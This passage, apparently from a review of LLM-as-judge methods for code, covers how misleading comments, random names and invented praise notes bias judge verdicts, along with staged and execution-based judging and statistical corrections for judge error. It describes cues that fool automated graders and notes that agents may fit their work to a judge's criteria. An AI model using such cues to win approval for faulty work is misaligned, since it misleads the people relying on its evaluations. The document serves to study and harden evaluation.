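The 2025 preprint by Moon and colleagues includes some of the judges' reasoning. One problem asks how long a group of people takes to travel through five stages with limited capacity. A working program computes the answer with a formula that ends in `- 1 + 5`, and the judge approved it. After the researchers added false descriptions, the judge rejected the program and offered a "correct" formula that ends in `+ 4`, which is equivalent. It made the same correction when the program came with a beginner's warning or an unused function.

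The other problem asks how many power strips someone needs to get a given number of sockets. The faulty program sometimes prints 0 when the answer is 1. The judge identified this fault and rejected the program. With the comment "correct code" at the top, it identified the same fault and wrote that the answer should be 1, but approved the program anyway. With random names, the reasoning itself contained a mistake, because the judge called the 0 correct.

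### Why writing tests first didn't remove the effect

Asking the judge to write test cases seems like a natural fix, because a test makes it consider what the program outputs. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs. The model read only the task and wrote at least three tests, each with an input and the expected output. In a separate prompt, it received the tests and the program and had to reason about whether the program would pass.

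This helped a little. False descriptions lowered approval of working programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. But the "correct code" comment still raised approval of working programs by 8.1 points, down from 8.4, and of faulty programs by 6.7 points, down from 11.7.

This happened because nobody ran the tests. The judge had to predict each output by reading the program, comments included, and could make the same mistakes as before. If the researchers had run the programs on the same inputs, each altered version would have produced the same outputs as its original, so even badly chosen tests would have given both versions the same result.

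But the extra step lowered Gemini's accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it approved only 63.8% of the working programs instead of 79.7%. Some of the expected outputs Gemini wrote may have been wrong, which would make a correct program appear to fail.

### Changing the instructions instead of the code

Zhao and colleagues changed the judge's instructions but not the programs. They tested twelve cues on the pairs from CodeJudgeBench, in which one answer is correct and the other wrong. One cue is the order of the answers. The other eleven are notes, made up without regard to the actual answers, that describe the two answers before the judge sees them. A note might present the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft.

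The table gives each note's description of the first answer. The two middle columns show how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, picked the correct program. The last column shows how often an OpenAI model, called "GPT" in the paper, picked the correct test case. To save money, the researchers tested GPT only with the correct answer first.

| Description of the first answer | Qwen, correct program first | Qwen, correct program second | GPT, correct test case first |
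|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 77.5% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 84.4% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.8% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 69.3% |
| Includes step-by-step reasoning | 73.8% | 31.7% | 82.7% |
| Written by the model AlphaCode2 | 66.1% | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 63.5% | 46.2% | 74.5% |
| In a style 90% of developers preferred | 58.3% | 47.2% | 62.8% |
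| Rich formatting and trivia | 54.7% | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| Focuses on the final answer | 49.1% | 56.2% | 75.0% |
| From "minority groups" | 48.1% | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 61.7% |

A note that makes the judge pick the first answer more often raises accuracy when that answer is correct and lowers accuracy when it is wrong. Averaged over both orders, Qwen picked the first program 58% of the time without a note and 92% of the time when the note praised its tone. Qwen's average accuracy stayed close to chance, at 53% without the note and 51% with it.

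Qwen3-4B, a general model of similar size, was a better judge but reacted similarly. The "refined revision" note raised its accuracy on programs from 67.5% to 76.7% when the correct program came first and lowered it from 75.4% to 65.5% when the correct program came second, so the average barely changed. On hard pairs, accuracy rose by about 15 points and fell by about 14, probably because it was harder to tell from the code itself which program was correct.

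Not every note helped the answer it described. When the note called the first answer "extended" and "highly detailed" and the second "concise", both Qwen models shifted towards the second. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of length bias, because a judge can be swayed by padding it doesn't detect and still mark down an answer that its instructions describe as long. The phrase "concise, to-the-point" also praises the second answer.

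The note about formatting and trivia reduced GPT's accuracy on test cases from 77.46% to 60.96%, even though it was attached to the correct answer. GPT seems to have counted the trivia against that answer. (The paper's introduction gives 62.51% for this note, but the full results list that figure for the AlphaCode2 note.) GPT was never tested with the correct answer in second place, so its gains are hard to interpret. The "refined revision" note raised its accuracy on code repairs from 82.9% to 92.5%, but the Qwen results suggest that accuracy would have fallen if the note had described the wrong repair. Zhao and colleagues treat such gains as a sign of bias.

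Real prompts can contain information similar to invented praise, though few developers would add such praise themselves. A coding agent may ask a judge to compare the agent's first draft with its "improved" version, or an answer may name the model that wrote it. A developer can remove these labels before the judge sees the answers. Praise inside an answer is harder to remove because it may be part of an explanation that the judge also has to grade.

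### Giving the same verdict twice

Zhao and colleagues also print a case in which Qwen3-4B reversed its verdict. One program tried only 1,000 candidate answers to save time. Without a note, the judge wrote that this shortcut might miss the best answer, and it chose the slower program. With a note that the first answer included step-by-step reasoning, it cited the shortcut's speed as an advantage and chose the faster program, which was the correct one. The note may have caused the switch, but the judge's replies were partly random. On programs of medium difficulty, it changed about 23% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again.

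To measure this randomness, the researchers gave each judge every prompt twice, with nothing changed, and counted how often the two verdicts matched:

consistency rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[first verdict on pair i = second verdict on pair i].

Consistency is how often a judge's repeated verdicts match. Unlike the conflict rate, it is measured without swapping the answers, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 100%. A judge that picks at random between two answers scores 50%. Without notes, GPT's consistency was 85.1% on programs, 92.6% on repairs and 69.9% on test cases. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 58.6%, 65.8% and 50.4%, so on test cases it was about as consistent as a judge picking at random.

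The note about a confident tone raised Qwen's consistency on programs to 86.1%, but not its accuracy. With the note, Qwen picked the first program about 92% of the time. A judge that picked the first program that often without reading either one would repeat its verdict in 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%, of cases, which is close to the measured 86.1%.

GPT showed a milder version of this. The note about formatting and trivia raised its consistency on test cases from 69.9% to a reported 81.6%, while its accuracy dropped by more than 16 points. The separate figures for easy, medium and hard pairs imply a rise to only about 76%.

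### Are comments and clear names real merits?

Comments and clear names make code better, so it might seem reasonable for a judge to reward them. Developers who maintain a program have good reason to care about its names, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected some working patches because the code was poor.

This defence doesn't fit most of the results, however. Moon and colleagues asked the judges only whether the code did the task. The comment "correct code" gives no information about how a program works. Random names and many unused functions make code worse, yet they often raised approval. False descriptions are a defect that a reviewer should want fixed, but they don't change the program's output, so a judge that rejects the program as incorrect because of them is assessing something other than whether it does the task.

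Mittal and colleagues found that when developers asked for changes to existing code, judges gave too little weight to whether the result was clear and explicit. In one example, the developer preferred the edit with more comments, while the judge preferred the one with fewer comments and more protection against errors.

Scoring correctness and readability separately avoids much of the confusion. For the string-reversing function, a careful reviewer might give these scores:

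| Version | Works? | Readability out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty loop | No | 4 |
| The faulty loop with "correct code" added | No | 4 |
| `return s[::-1]` | Yes | 5 |
| `return s[::-1]` with `s` renamed to 24 random letters | Yes | 2 |

A single overall score hides the difference between correctness and readability. If a judge gives a faulty program 2 out of 10 for correctness and 9 for readability, and gives a working program 9 and 2, both programs average 5.5. The Vicuna template that StarChat's developers adapted had this weakness. Comparing readability only among programs that work is safer.

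If a judge has to assess correctness without tests, a developer can remove the code's comments first and save the original for a separate prompt about readability. A parser should remove them, because a `#` inside a string isn't a comment. Some comments have to stay. In Go, for example, a `//go:build` line controls whether the compiler includes the file.

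## Judges that get references, reason in stages or run the code

A judge model can accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, for a total of 20 trials, and accepted a wrong answer in 14. When the researchers told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed in six trials. When they had it solve the problem in a separate prompt and then showed it that solution as a reference, it failed in three.

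In both improved versions, GPT-4 solved the problem itself before grading. One version had it do this inside the grading prompt, where it could see the candidates' answers, and the other used a separate prompt that hid them. A wrong step in the prompt makes a model more likely to write the same step, and Zheng and colleagues found many cases in which GPT-4 repeated exactly the mistake it was supposed to catch. For example, a judge that reads a string-reversing loop over `range(len(s) - 1, 0, -1)`, which skips the first character, may write the same range in its own solution and conclude that the loop is right.

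The reference takes one extra call per question to generate, and a developer can reuse it for every assistant. With so few trials, the difference between six failures and three could easily be luck. The method also depends on the judge solving the problem correctly, because a wrong reference can make the judge reject correct answers.

Even with a correct reference, a judge can reject a working solution because it looks different from the reference, as may have happened in LMR-BENCH.

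### ICE-Score: criteria in the prompt

In *ICE-Score*, Zhuo (2023) adapted judging to code by writing the scoring standard into the prompt. The judge gets the problem, the program, a definition of one criterion and, optionally, a reference solution. It identifies what the problem requires, compares the program with those requirements and gives a score from 0 to 4. For correctness, 0 means that the program would fail every possible test and 4 that it would pass them all. Zhuo also tells the judge that length doesn't determine correctness and instructs it to check the code line by line. In the basic version, however, the judge returns only a number, so it can't do this checking in writing. The method is cheap because each program needs only one call and a very short reply.

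Zhuo used ChatGPT as the judge and compared its ICE-Score ratings with developers' ratings of how useful short Python programs were. The programs were written for 472 tasks from CoNaLa, a collection based on Stack Overflow questions. The Kendall correlation within each task averaged 0.556, against 0.505 for the best older measure, which compares a program with a reference. On HumanEval problems in four languages, ICE-Score's correlation with test results was 0.336, against 0.253 for the best older measure, so it is still a weak guide to whether a program works.

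When Zhuo pooled all the programs, asking ChatGPT to reason step by step raised its correlation with the developers' ratings from 0.546 to 0.579. GPT-4 reached 0.592 without step-by-step reasoning.

### CodeJudge: analysis first, verdict second

*CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) splits the evaluation into two prompts. In the first, the judge lists what the task requires, examines the program's logic and reports any requirement the program doesn't meet. In the second, it reads this report and decides whether the program is correct, answering "Yes" or "No". A script converts the answer to 1 or 0. With ChatGPT, the method took two to three seconds per program.

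A second version of CodeJudge produces a score for partly correct code. The judge receives a list of eight kinds of fault and reports which ones it finds. Each kind has a fixed penalty:

| Severity | Kinds of fault | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Different method, missing import, no handling of unexpected errors, inefficiency | 0 |
| Small | Edge case not handled | 5 |
| Major | Logic error | 50 |
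| Fatal | Undefined function or variable, incomplete code | 100 |

If S, M and F are the numbers of small, major and fatal faults, then

score = max(0, 100 − 5S − 50M − 100F) / 100.

(The formula printed in the paper has a stray minus sign, but the paper's example scores follow this version.)

The faulty `reverse` function returns "cb" for "abc". A judge might report a logic error because the loop skips the first character, an unhandled edge case because a one-letter string comes back empty, and some inefficiency, which carries no penalty. The score would be (100 − 50 − 5) / 100, or 0.45. But the first two faults are the same mistake, so the judge has counted it twice. If it had reported only the edge case, the score would be 0.95. The result therefore depends heavily on how the judge labels a fault. The penalties can also conflict with execution, since a program with a missing import loses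 no points but may crash as soon as someone runs it.

Tong and Zhang chose the penalties that worked best on 32 HumanEval tasks. They then compared CodeJudge's yes-or-no version with ICE-Score and with a prompt that simply asks whether the code is correct. ChatGPT was the judge for all three, and test results were the standard. Each cell gives the accuracy with a reference solution, then without one:

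| Method | HumanEval-X (introductory) | APPS (competition level) | BigCodeBench (many library calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 76.0% / 65.2% | 52.7% / 40.3% | 65.8% / 41.7% |
| ICE-Score | 70.9% / 62.5% | 60.0% / 52.0% | 66.9% / 46.5% |
| CodeJudge | 80.6% / 73.1% | 68.3% / 57.0% | 74.6% / 54.6% |

The staged analysis and the reference both helped on every set, with the reference adding between 7 and 24 points. On CoNaLa, where the standard was developers' ratings of usefulness, the reference lowered CodeJudge's correlation with the ratings from 0.538 to 0.457, possibly because the judge gave too much weight to differences from the reference. The developers also rated the reference solutions as less than perfect, at an average of 3.4 out of 4.

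References helped a lot on harder problems with tests, so the survey by He and colleagues is too broad when it cites Zhuo's results as evidence that references don't generally improve the evaluation of code. Results for the same prompt can also vary between studies. Zhuo found that a reference made almost no difference to ICE-Score's correlation on CoNaLa (0.554 with it and 0.556 without). When Tong and Zhang ran ICE-Score again, possibly with a different version of ChatGPT, adding the reference lowered its correlation from 0.462 to 0.253.

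More reasoning didn't always help. When Tong and Zhang added a general instruction to think step by step, CodeJudge's accuracy on HumanEval-X fell from 81.6% to 78.6%. In one case, the judge noticed that the program under review was an empty function, wrote a complete solution of its own, and then concluded that "this code snippet" covered the requirements, so the second prompt received a favourable report on the judge's code instead of the assistant's.

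Tong and Zhang also read 600 of CodeJudge's wrong verdicts. In 53%, the judge was wrong about what the code did, and in 26%, it was wrong about the task. In the other 21%, it faulted code for lacking error handling that the task didn't require.

Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, divided the work differently for Bash, a language for controlling computers from the command line. Their judge lists what the task requires and what the program does, then checks that the program does everything required and nothing else. The check for extra actions can catch a command that deletes old log files as requested but also deletes something else. On three sets of 50 tasks, with execution results as the standard, the method beat ICE-Score by up to 8%, or about four programs in a set.

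### MCTS-Judge: searching for a line of reasoning

A judge that starts with a wrong assumption may spend the rest of its analysis defending it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-Judge*, had the judge try several lines of reasoning and keep track of which ones seemed reliable. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the task, without the program, and writes tests. It reviews each expected output several times and discards any test that it doesn't confirm every time.
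2. The judge examines one aspect of the program and answers yes or no. It then chooses another aspect, and continues until the path of checks reaches a set length.
3. The path's verdict combines a majority vote over these answers with one overall assessment.
4. The judge imitates a code interpreter. It gets some of the test inputs without their outputs, traces the program line by line and predicts what it returns. The program passes this simulated run only if every prediction matches the expected output.
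5. If the path's verdict matches the simulated result, every check on the path earns a reward.
6. After several rounds, the system draws one path at random, favouring those with higher rewards, and returns its verdict.

To choose the next check, the search balances past success against the need to try something new. For a check with total reward Q that the search has visited N times, it calculates

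Q / N + α × √(ln N_parent / N),

where N_parent is the number of visits to the previous step and α sets the weight of exploration. Suppose the previous step has had 10 visits and α is 1. A check with a reward of 3 from four visits gets 0.75 + 0.76 = 1.51. A check with a reward of 1 from two visits gets 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the formula favours it despite its worse record. The system combines this choice with the judge's own opinion on which check would add most.

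The best result came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, a small open model, on 100 competition problems from APPS. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 80% with the reference solution in the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview reached 78% and 75%, so the small model beat o1-mini by only two problems. The small model used about 2,500 tokens per program, compared with about 3,800 for o1-mini and 5,600 for o1-preview. The average gain across five base models and three benchmarks was 14 points.

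The search alone accounted for less than half of the improvement. Running all the checks once and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 41% to 54%. Tree search with simpler rewards reached 65%, and rewards from the simulated run raised this to 78%. GPT-4o reached only 55% when it relied on test cases alone, so unreliable tests can evidently still help as a cross-check on separate reasoning.

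Step 4 did not run the code, and neither did the test-writing prompts of Moon and colleagues. A judge that traces a loop incorrectly can predict the wrong output and then reward a path that contains the same mistake.

### Do newer judges still need the stages?

Reasoning models already work through a problem at length before answering, and they were the most accurate judges on CodeJudgeBench. Elaborate prompts also help less when a model already judges well. On HumanEval-X, GPT-4o-mini scored 85.2% with a simple question, 85.8% with CodeJudge and 87.4% with MCTS-Judge, while o1-mini scored 92.4%. But reasoning cannot supply missing facts about a project or show what a program does when it runs, so recent systems concentrate on giving the judge better evidence.

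### Rubrics written for one task

A rubric is a checklist of separate criteria. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write one for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent explored the project's files and wrote criteria about the scope of the edits, the requirements, shortcuts such as weakened tests, and behaviour at run time. Each criterion has a weight w from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). GPT-5 then read a patch and gave each criterion an s of 1 or 0, without running anything. The score is

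S = Σ(w × s) / Σw.

If a patch meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but fails one with a weight of 1, it scores 5/6, or 0.83.

The researchers had two models write 16 patches per issue and used several methods to pick the best one. The figures are the shares of issues for which the chosen patch passed the project's real tests:

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
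|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Running tests written by the agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to the agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's opinion, without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Using the real tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-32B, the rubric achieved 63% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 50% for GPT-5 judging unaided. Using the agent's own patch as a reference worked worse than using no reference, probably because correct patches can look different. An agent has to explore the project once per issue, but its rubric can then be used to judge any number of patches.

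Rubrics can also be too strict. The researchers looked at patches that passed the real tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, for example because the patch missed the underlying cause or an edge case. It classified the other 46% as overly specific, redundant or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 had also done the grading, so a human check of these labels would be more convincing.

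### Panels of judges

A panel combines verdicts from several judges, or from one model in several roles. In a system that He and colleagues describe for grading code summaries, models act as a reviewer, the code's author, an editor and a systems analyst. Another system assigns correctness, readability and speed to different judges. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) instead combines several ways of assessing correctness, whereas ICE-Score uses only a direct rating. Each extra judge or strategy adds at least one model call.

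Panels work best when their members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of programs and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they always make the same errors, the vote is still wrong on 20%. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents as judges of code that converts neuroscience data, and found that a judge with a reference solution agreed more closely with a judge without one than with either human rater. Both judges found most of the real problems but also raised many false alarms. The researchers therefore tried a combined judge that reported a problem only if both agents did, which reduces false alarms but risks missing more faults.

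Averaging scores is also a problem because some judges are more generous than others. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5 regraded 30 programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already scored. It gave 0.67 points more to code from Anthropic's models and 1.08 points more to code from Google's. One program received a perfect 10 even though an automatic check had found that it imported code from another service, so a panel of judges can't replace a simple check where one can settle the question.

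### Judges that build and open the program

When an assistant delivers a whole application, a judge can't assess it properly from the source code alone. *AgencyBench* (2026) uses one judge for the code, another for visual output, and an agent that plays the user. The code judge has to cite specific files or lines when it identifies a failure.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more fully validated system. It uses 129 tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions with coding agents, including the files and software each user started with. After a candidate agent finishes a task, judge agents inspect the source code, run the program and look at its interface. They grade 11 qualities from 0 to 2, three times each, so one application requires 33 grades. Accuracy counts for 50% of the total, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%.

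One agent built the server side of a workflow manager but left a placeholder where the pages should have been. Tests of the individual server functions could have passed, but a user would have had nothing to click on. The judge gave the interface a 0. After this feedback, the agent added pages and forms, and the grade rose to 2.

To validate the judge, two people graded each application independently and a third settled the final grades. The first version of the judge didn't agree with these grades well enough, so the researchers refined its instructions over several rounds. It then matched 93.0% of the final grades, compared with 92.9% for human raters. This figure counts 1 and 2 as the same grade, so it measures only agreement on whether a quality got a 0. If zeros were rare, much of that agreement could be chance. On exact grades, the judge did as well as people on some qualities, such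 as architecture, but the researchers say its overall agreement with humans still needs improvement.

Revisions based on the judge's feedback raised scores by an average of 10 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. A second attempt without feedback helped less. But the same rubric was used to guide the revisions and grade the results, so part of the gain may come from agents fitting their work to this judge's criteria.

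### When the judge writes the tests

Running a program shows what it returns, but a judge that writes its own tests must also work out what the program should return, and most of its mistakes occur there. *Nexus* (2025) examined faulty tests that GPT-4.1-nano had written for HumanEval problems and found that 89% had a valid input but the wrong expected output. Even if each expected output has only a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a correct program will fail at least one of five tests 41% of the time.

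If the judge reads the program before writing the tests, it may work out that the faulty `reverse` function turns "abc" into "cb" and record "cb" as the expected output. The faulty program then passes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests written from faulty code caught about 14% of faults instead of 25%. A judge should therefore write tests from the task description alone, as GPT-4o did for MCTS-Judge. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also recommends checking expected outputs against a specification or with developers.

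Other tests fail for reasons unrelated to the program's correctness. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 72.1% of 14,320 model-written tests were usable, and most of the rest failed to compile, failed when run or were placeholders. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026), GPT-4o's tests often rejected correct code because the model lacked information about the project or compared more than the test called for. Complete evaluations are even harder to write. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 30% of the evaluations that leading coding assistants wrote for AI agents ran successfully.

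These problems help explain why the agent-written tests did worse than GPT-5's opinion at choosing patches, even though they involved running the code. Human review is a limited safeguard, as the title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) makes plain. (An assertion is the line of a test that states the expected result.)

A developer can find some faults without knowing the expected output. If a task has only one right answer for each input and two assistants' programs return different results for the same input, at least one program is wrong. The developer can run both programs on many inputs and have a person work out the right answer only where the results differ. This won't catch mistakes that both programs share, which are more likely if the assistants come from the same model family.

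## How to correct a judge's errors and report its scores

A developer who knows how often a judge accepts working programs and how often it accepts faulty ones can estimate an assistant's real pass rate from the judged one. Measuring those two rates requires programs that someone has labeled correct or faulty using thorough tests or expert review. The corrected figure is usually much less precise than the raw one looks, and it can be badly wrong if the labeled programs were written by a different assistant.

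### From the judged pass rate to the real one

Suppose a share p of an assistant's programs work, and the judge accepts a share a of the working programs and a share f of the faulty ones (its false acceptance rate). As in the earlier calculation for GPT-4-turbo, the judged pass rate q is the sum of the two kinds of accepted programs:

q = pa + (1 − p)f.

The right-hand side equals f + p(a − f). Subtracting f and dividing by a − f gives the real pass rate:

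p = (q − f) / (a − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if a is larger than f. A judge that accepts working and faulty programs equally often gives every assistant the same score, and no calculation can recover p from that score.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of working programs and 50% of faulty ones, the same false acceptance rate as GPT-4-turbo on Java. An assistant with a real pass rate of 60% would score 74%, and one with a real pass rate of 70% would score 78%. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from ten points to four. This judge overrates assistants whose real pass rate is below 83% and underrates those above it.

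Now suppose the weaker assistant writes in a polished style that makes the judge accept 70% of its faulty programs:

| Assistant | Real pass rate | f | Judged pass rate | Corrected with f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 70% | 0.5 | 78% | 70% |
| Weaker, plain style | 60% | 0.5 | 74% | 60% |
| Weaker, polished style | 60% | 0.7 | 82% | 80% |

The polished assistant now ranks first. Correcting both assistants with the same f enlarges the error in its score, because the correction divides that error by a − f (here 0.4). Corrected with its own f of 0.7, the polished assistant scores 60% again. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each assistant.

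This reversal also happens with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with an a − f of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates in the same formula removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

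In maths, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's a − f didn't differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So the lack of a significant difference in error rates isn't enough to justify using the same rates for both models, especially when the models are close. The judge was grading exam answers rather than programs, but comments and names irrelevant to correctness also affect the verdicts of code judges, so there is no reason to expect the error rates of code judges to be more stable.

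The judge's error rates can also vary within one assistant's output, for example between easy and hard tasks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore allows different error rates for different groups of answers.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, a study led from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to correct many judges at once. They had 14 language models write feedback on each of 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged every comment in the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from five of those six took about 200 hours.

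Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the judges' overall accuracy hid this weakness. If a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, a real difference of ten percentage points in how often two models give valid feedback appears as only about two points in the judge's scores.

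Majority voting among the 14 judges helped only a little at first. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 14.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. Much of this error came from missing verdicts, since 9.7% of the judges' outputs didn't match the required format. After the researchers repaired most of these outputs, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. Rejecting any comment that at least four judges called invalid lowered it to 2.8 points. But more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could catch them.

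The researchers then applied the formula for the judged pass rate, q = pa + (1 − p)f, to the approval rate each of the 14 judges gave each of the 14 models. This gives 196 equations with only 42 unknowns: one p for each model that wrote feedback, and one a and one f for each judge. A program searched for the best-fitting values. Without human labels, it relied mostly on the judges' verdicts and was off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five, the maximum error fell to 1.2 points.

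That last figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers calibrated on five of the six labelled models and had only one left to test on. Each "maximum" is therefore a single error, and 1.2 is the average over the six possible choices of test model. The six models were also similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their feedback valid. Predicting each model's share from the average of the other five, without a judge, would be off by 2.3 points on average. The judges did add information, but this test can't show how well the method would work on a much weaker model. The method also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and Fiedler's biology results show that it can fail badly.

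### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many cheap judge verdicts with a few trusted labels for the same assistant. It measures the error in the judge's average on the labelled programs, then subtracts that error from the judge's average on the rest. Judging more programs makes the estimate more precise without adding bias, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains.

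For example, suppose an assistant writes 1,100 programs. The developer picks 100 at random and checks them carefully, and 60 of them work. The judge accepts 54 of these 60 and 20 of the 40 faulty ones, or 74 in all, so its acceptance rate is 14 points too high. It accepts 76% of the other 1,000 programs. Subtracting the 14 points gives an estimate that 62% of them work.

A weight, λ, controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

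estimate = labelled pass rate + λ × (judged rate on the other programs − judged rate on the labelled programs).

Basic PPI sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight. With λ at 0, only the labels count. The correction based on error rates fits the same formula, as Fiedler shows, with λ equal to 1/(a − f). These are the results for the example:

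| Method | λ | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 60% | ±9.6 points |
| PPI++ | 0.5 | 61% | ±8.7 points |
| Basic PPI | 1 | 62% | ±10.0 points |
| Correction with error rates | 2.5 | 65% | ±20 points |

The judge's acceptance rate was 2 percentage points higher on the unlabelled programs than on the labelled ones, which could easily be chance. The error-rate correction increases this difference to 5 points, while PPI++ reduces it to 1. With a judge this weak, basic PPI is slightly less precise than using the labels alone.

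The correction with error rates is still useful when the labels come from an earlier version of the assistant. Suppose 50% of the old version's programs worked and the judge accepted 70%, while 70% of the new version's programs work and the judge accepts 78%. Basic PPI subtracts the old error of 20 points and gives 58%. The correction with error rates gives (0.78 − 0.5) / 0.4, or 70%, which is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for this reason. But it gives the right answer only if a and f, the rates at which the judge accepts working and failing programs, have stayed the same, and a new version with a different style may change them. PPI++ is safer if a developer can label a random sample of the new version's programs.

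### Confidence intervals for judged scores

The raw score in the example, 76% of 1,000 programs, has a margin of only 2.6 points. This margin covers the luck of which programs the judge happened to see, but not the judge's mistakes, so the interval excludes all four estimates in the table. For the correction with error rates, Lee and colleagues include both sources of uncertainty. Leaving out some small adjustments, the standard error is

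√( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × a(1 − a)/m₁ ) / (a − f),

where n is the number of judged programs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of faulty and working programs with labels. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. Judging more programs shrinks only the first term. In the example, even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin from 20 points to about 18.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Labelling a working program narrows the interval by a different amount than labelling a faulty one, so the researchers suggest labelling about ten of each first and then deciding how to divide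 the remaining labels.

These corrections are needed even when a judge agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that ran significance tests directly on judges' scores. The tests detected too many differences that didn't exist, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge adds very little random noise. If it consistently gives one assistant an extra fifth of a point for style, the test detects that small bonus, which is then mistaken for a real difference in quality.

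### How many labels a judge can save

In the example, PPI++ narrowed the margin from 9.6 to 8.7 points, which is what about 22 extra labels would have achieved. With unlimited judging, the gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the labels. A set of m labels becomes as informative as

m / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. The example judge has a ρ² of 0.2, so 100 labels could do the work of 125 at most. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, where 100 labels do the work of 167, and too poor to use below 0.2.

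Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller. This limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge. A stronger judge can save more labels when it assesses a small assistant.

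Correcting a judge's scores with its error rates can give a worse estimate than using no judge at all. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the same labels to measure the pass rate directly. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right more than 85% of the time, and just above that threshold the correction helps only when the real pass rate is close to 50%. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, it helps when the real rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so the correction can help on an easier task.

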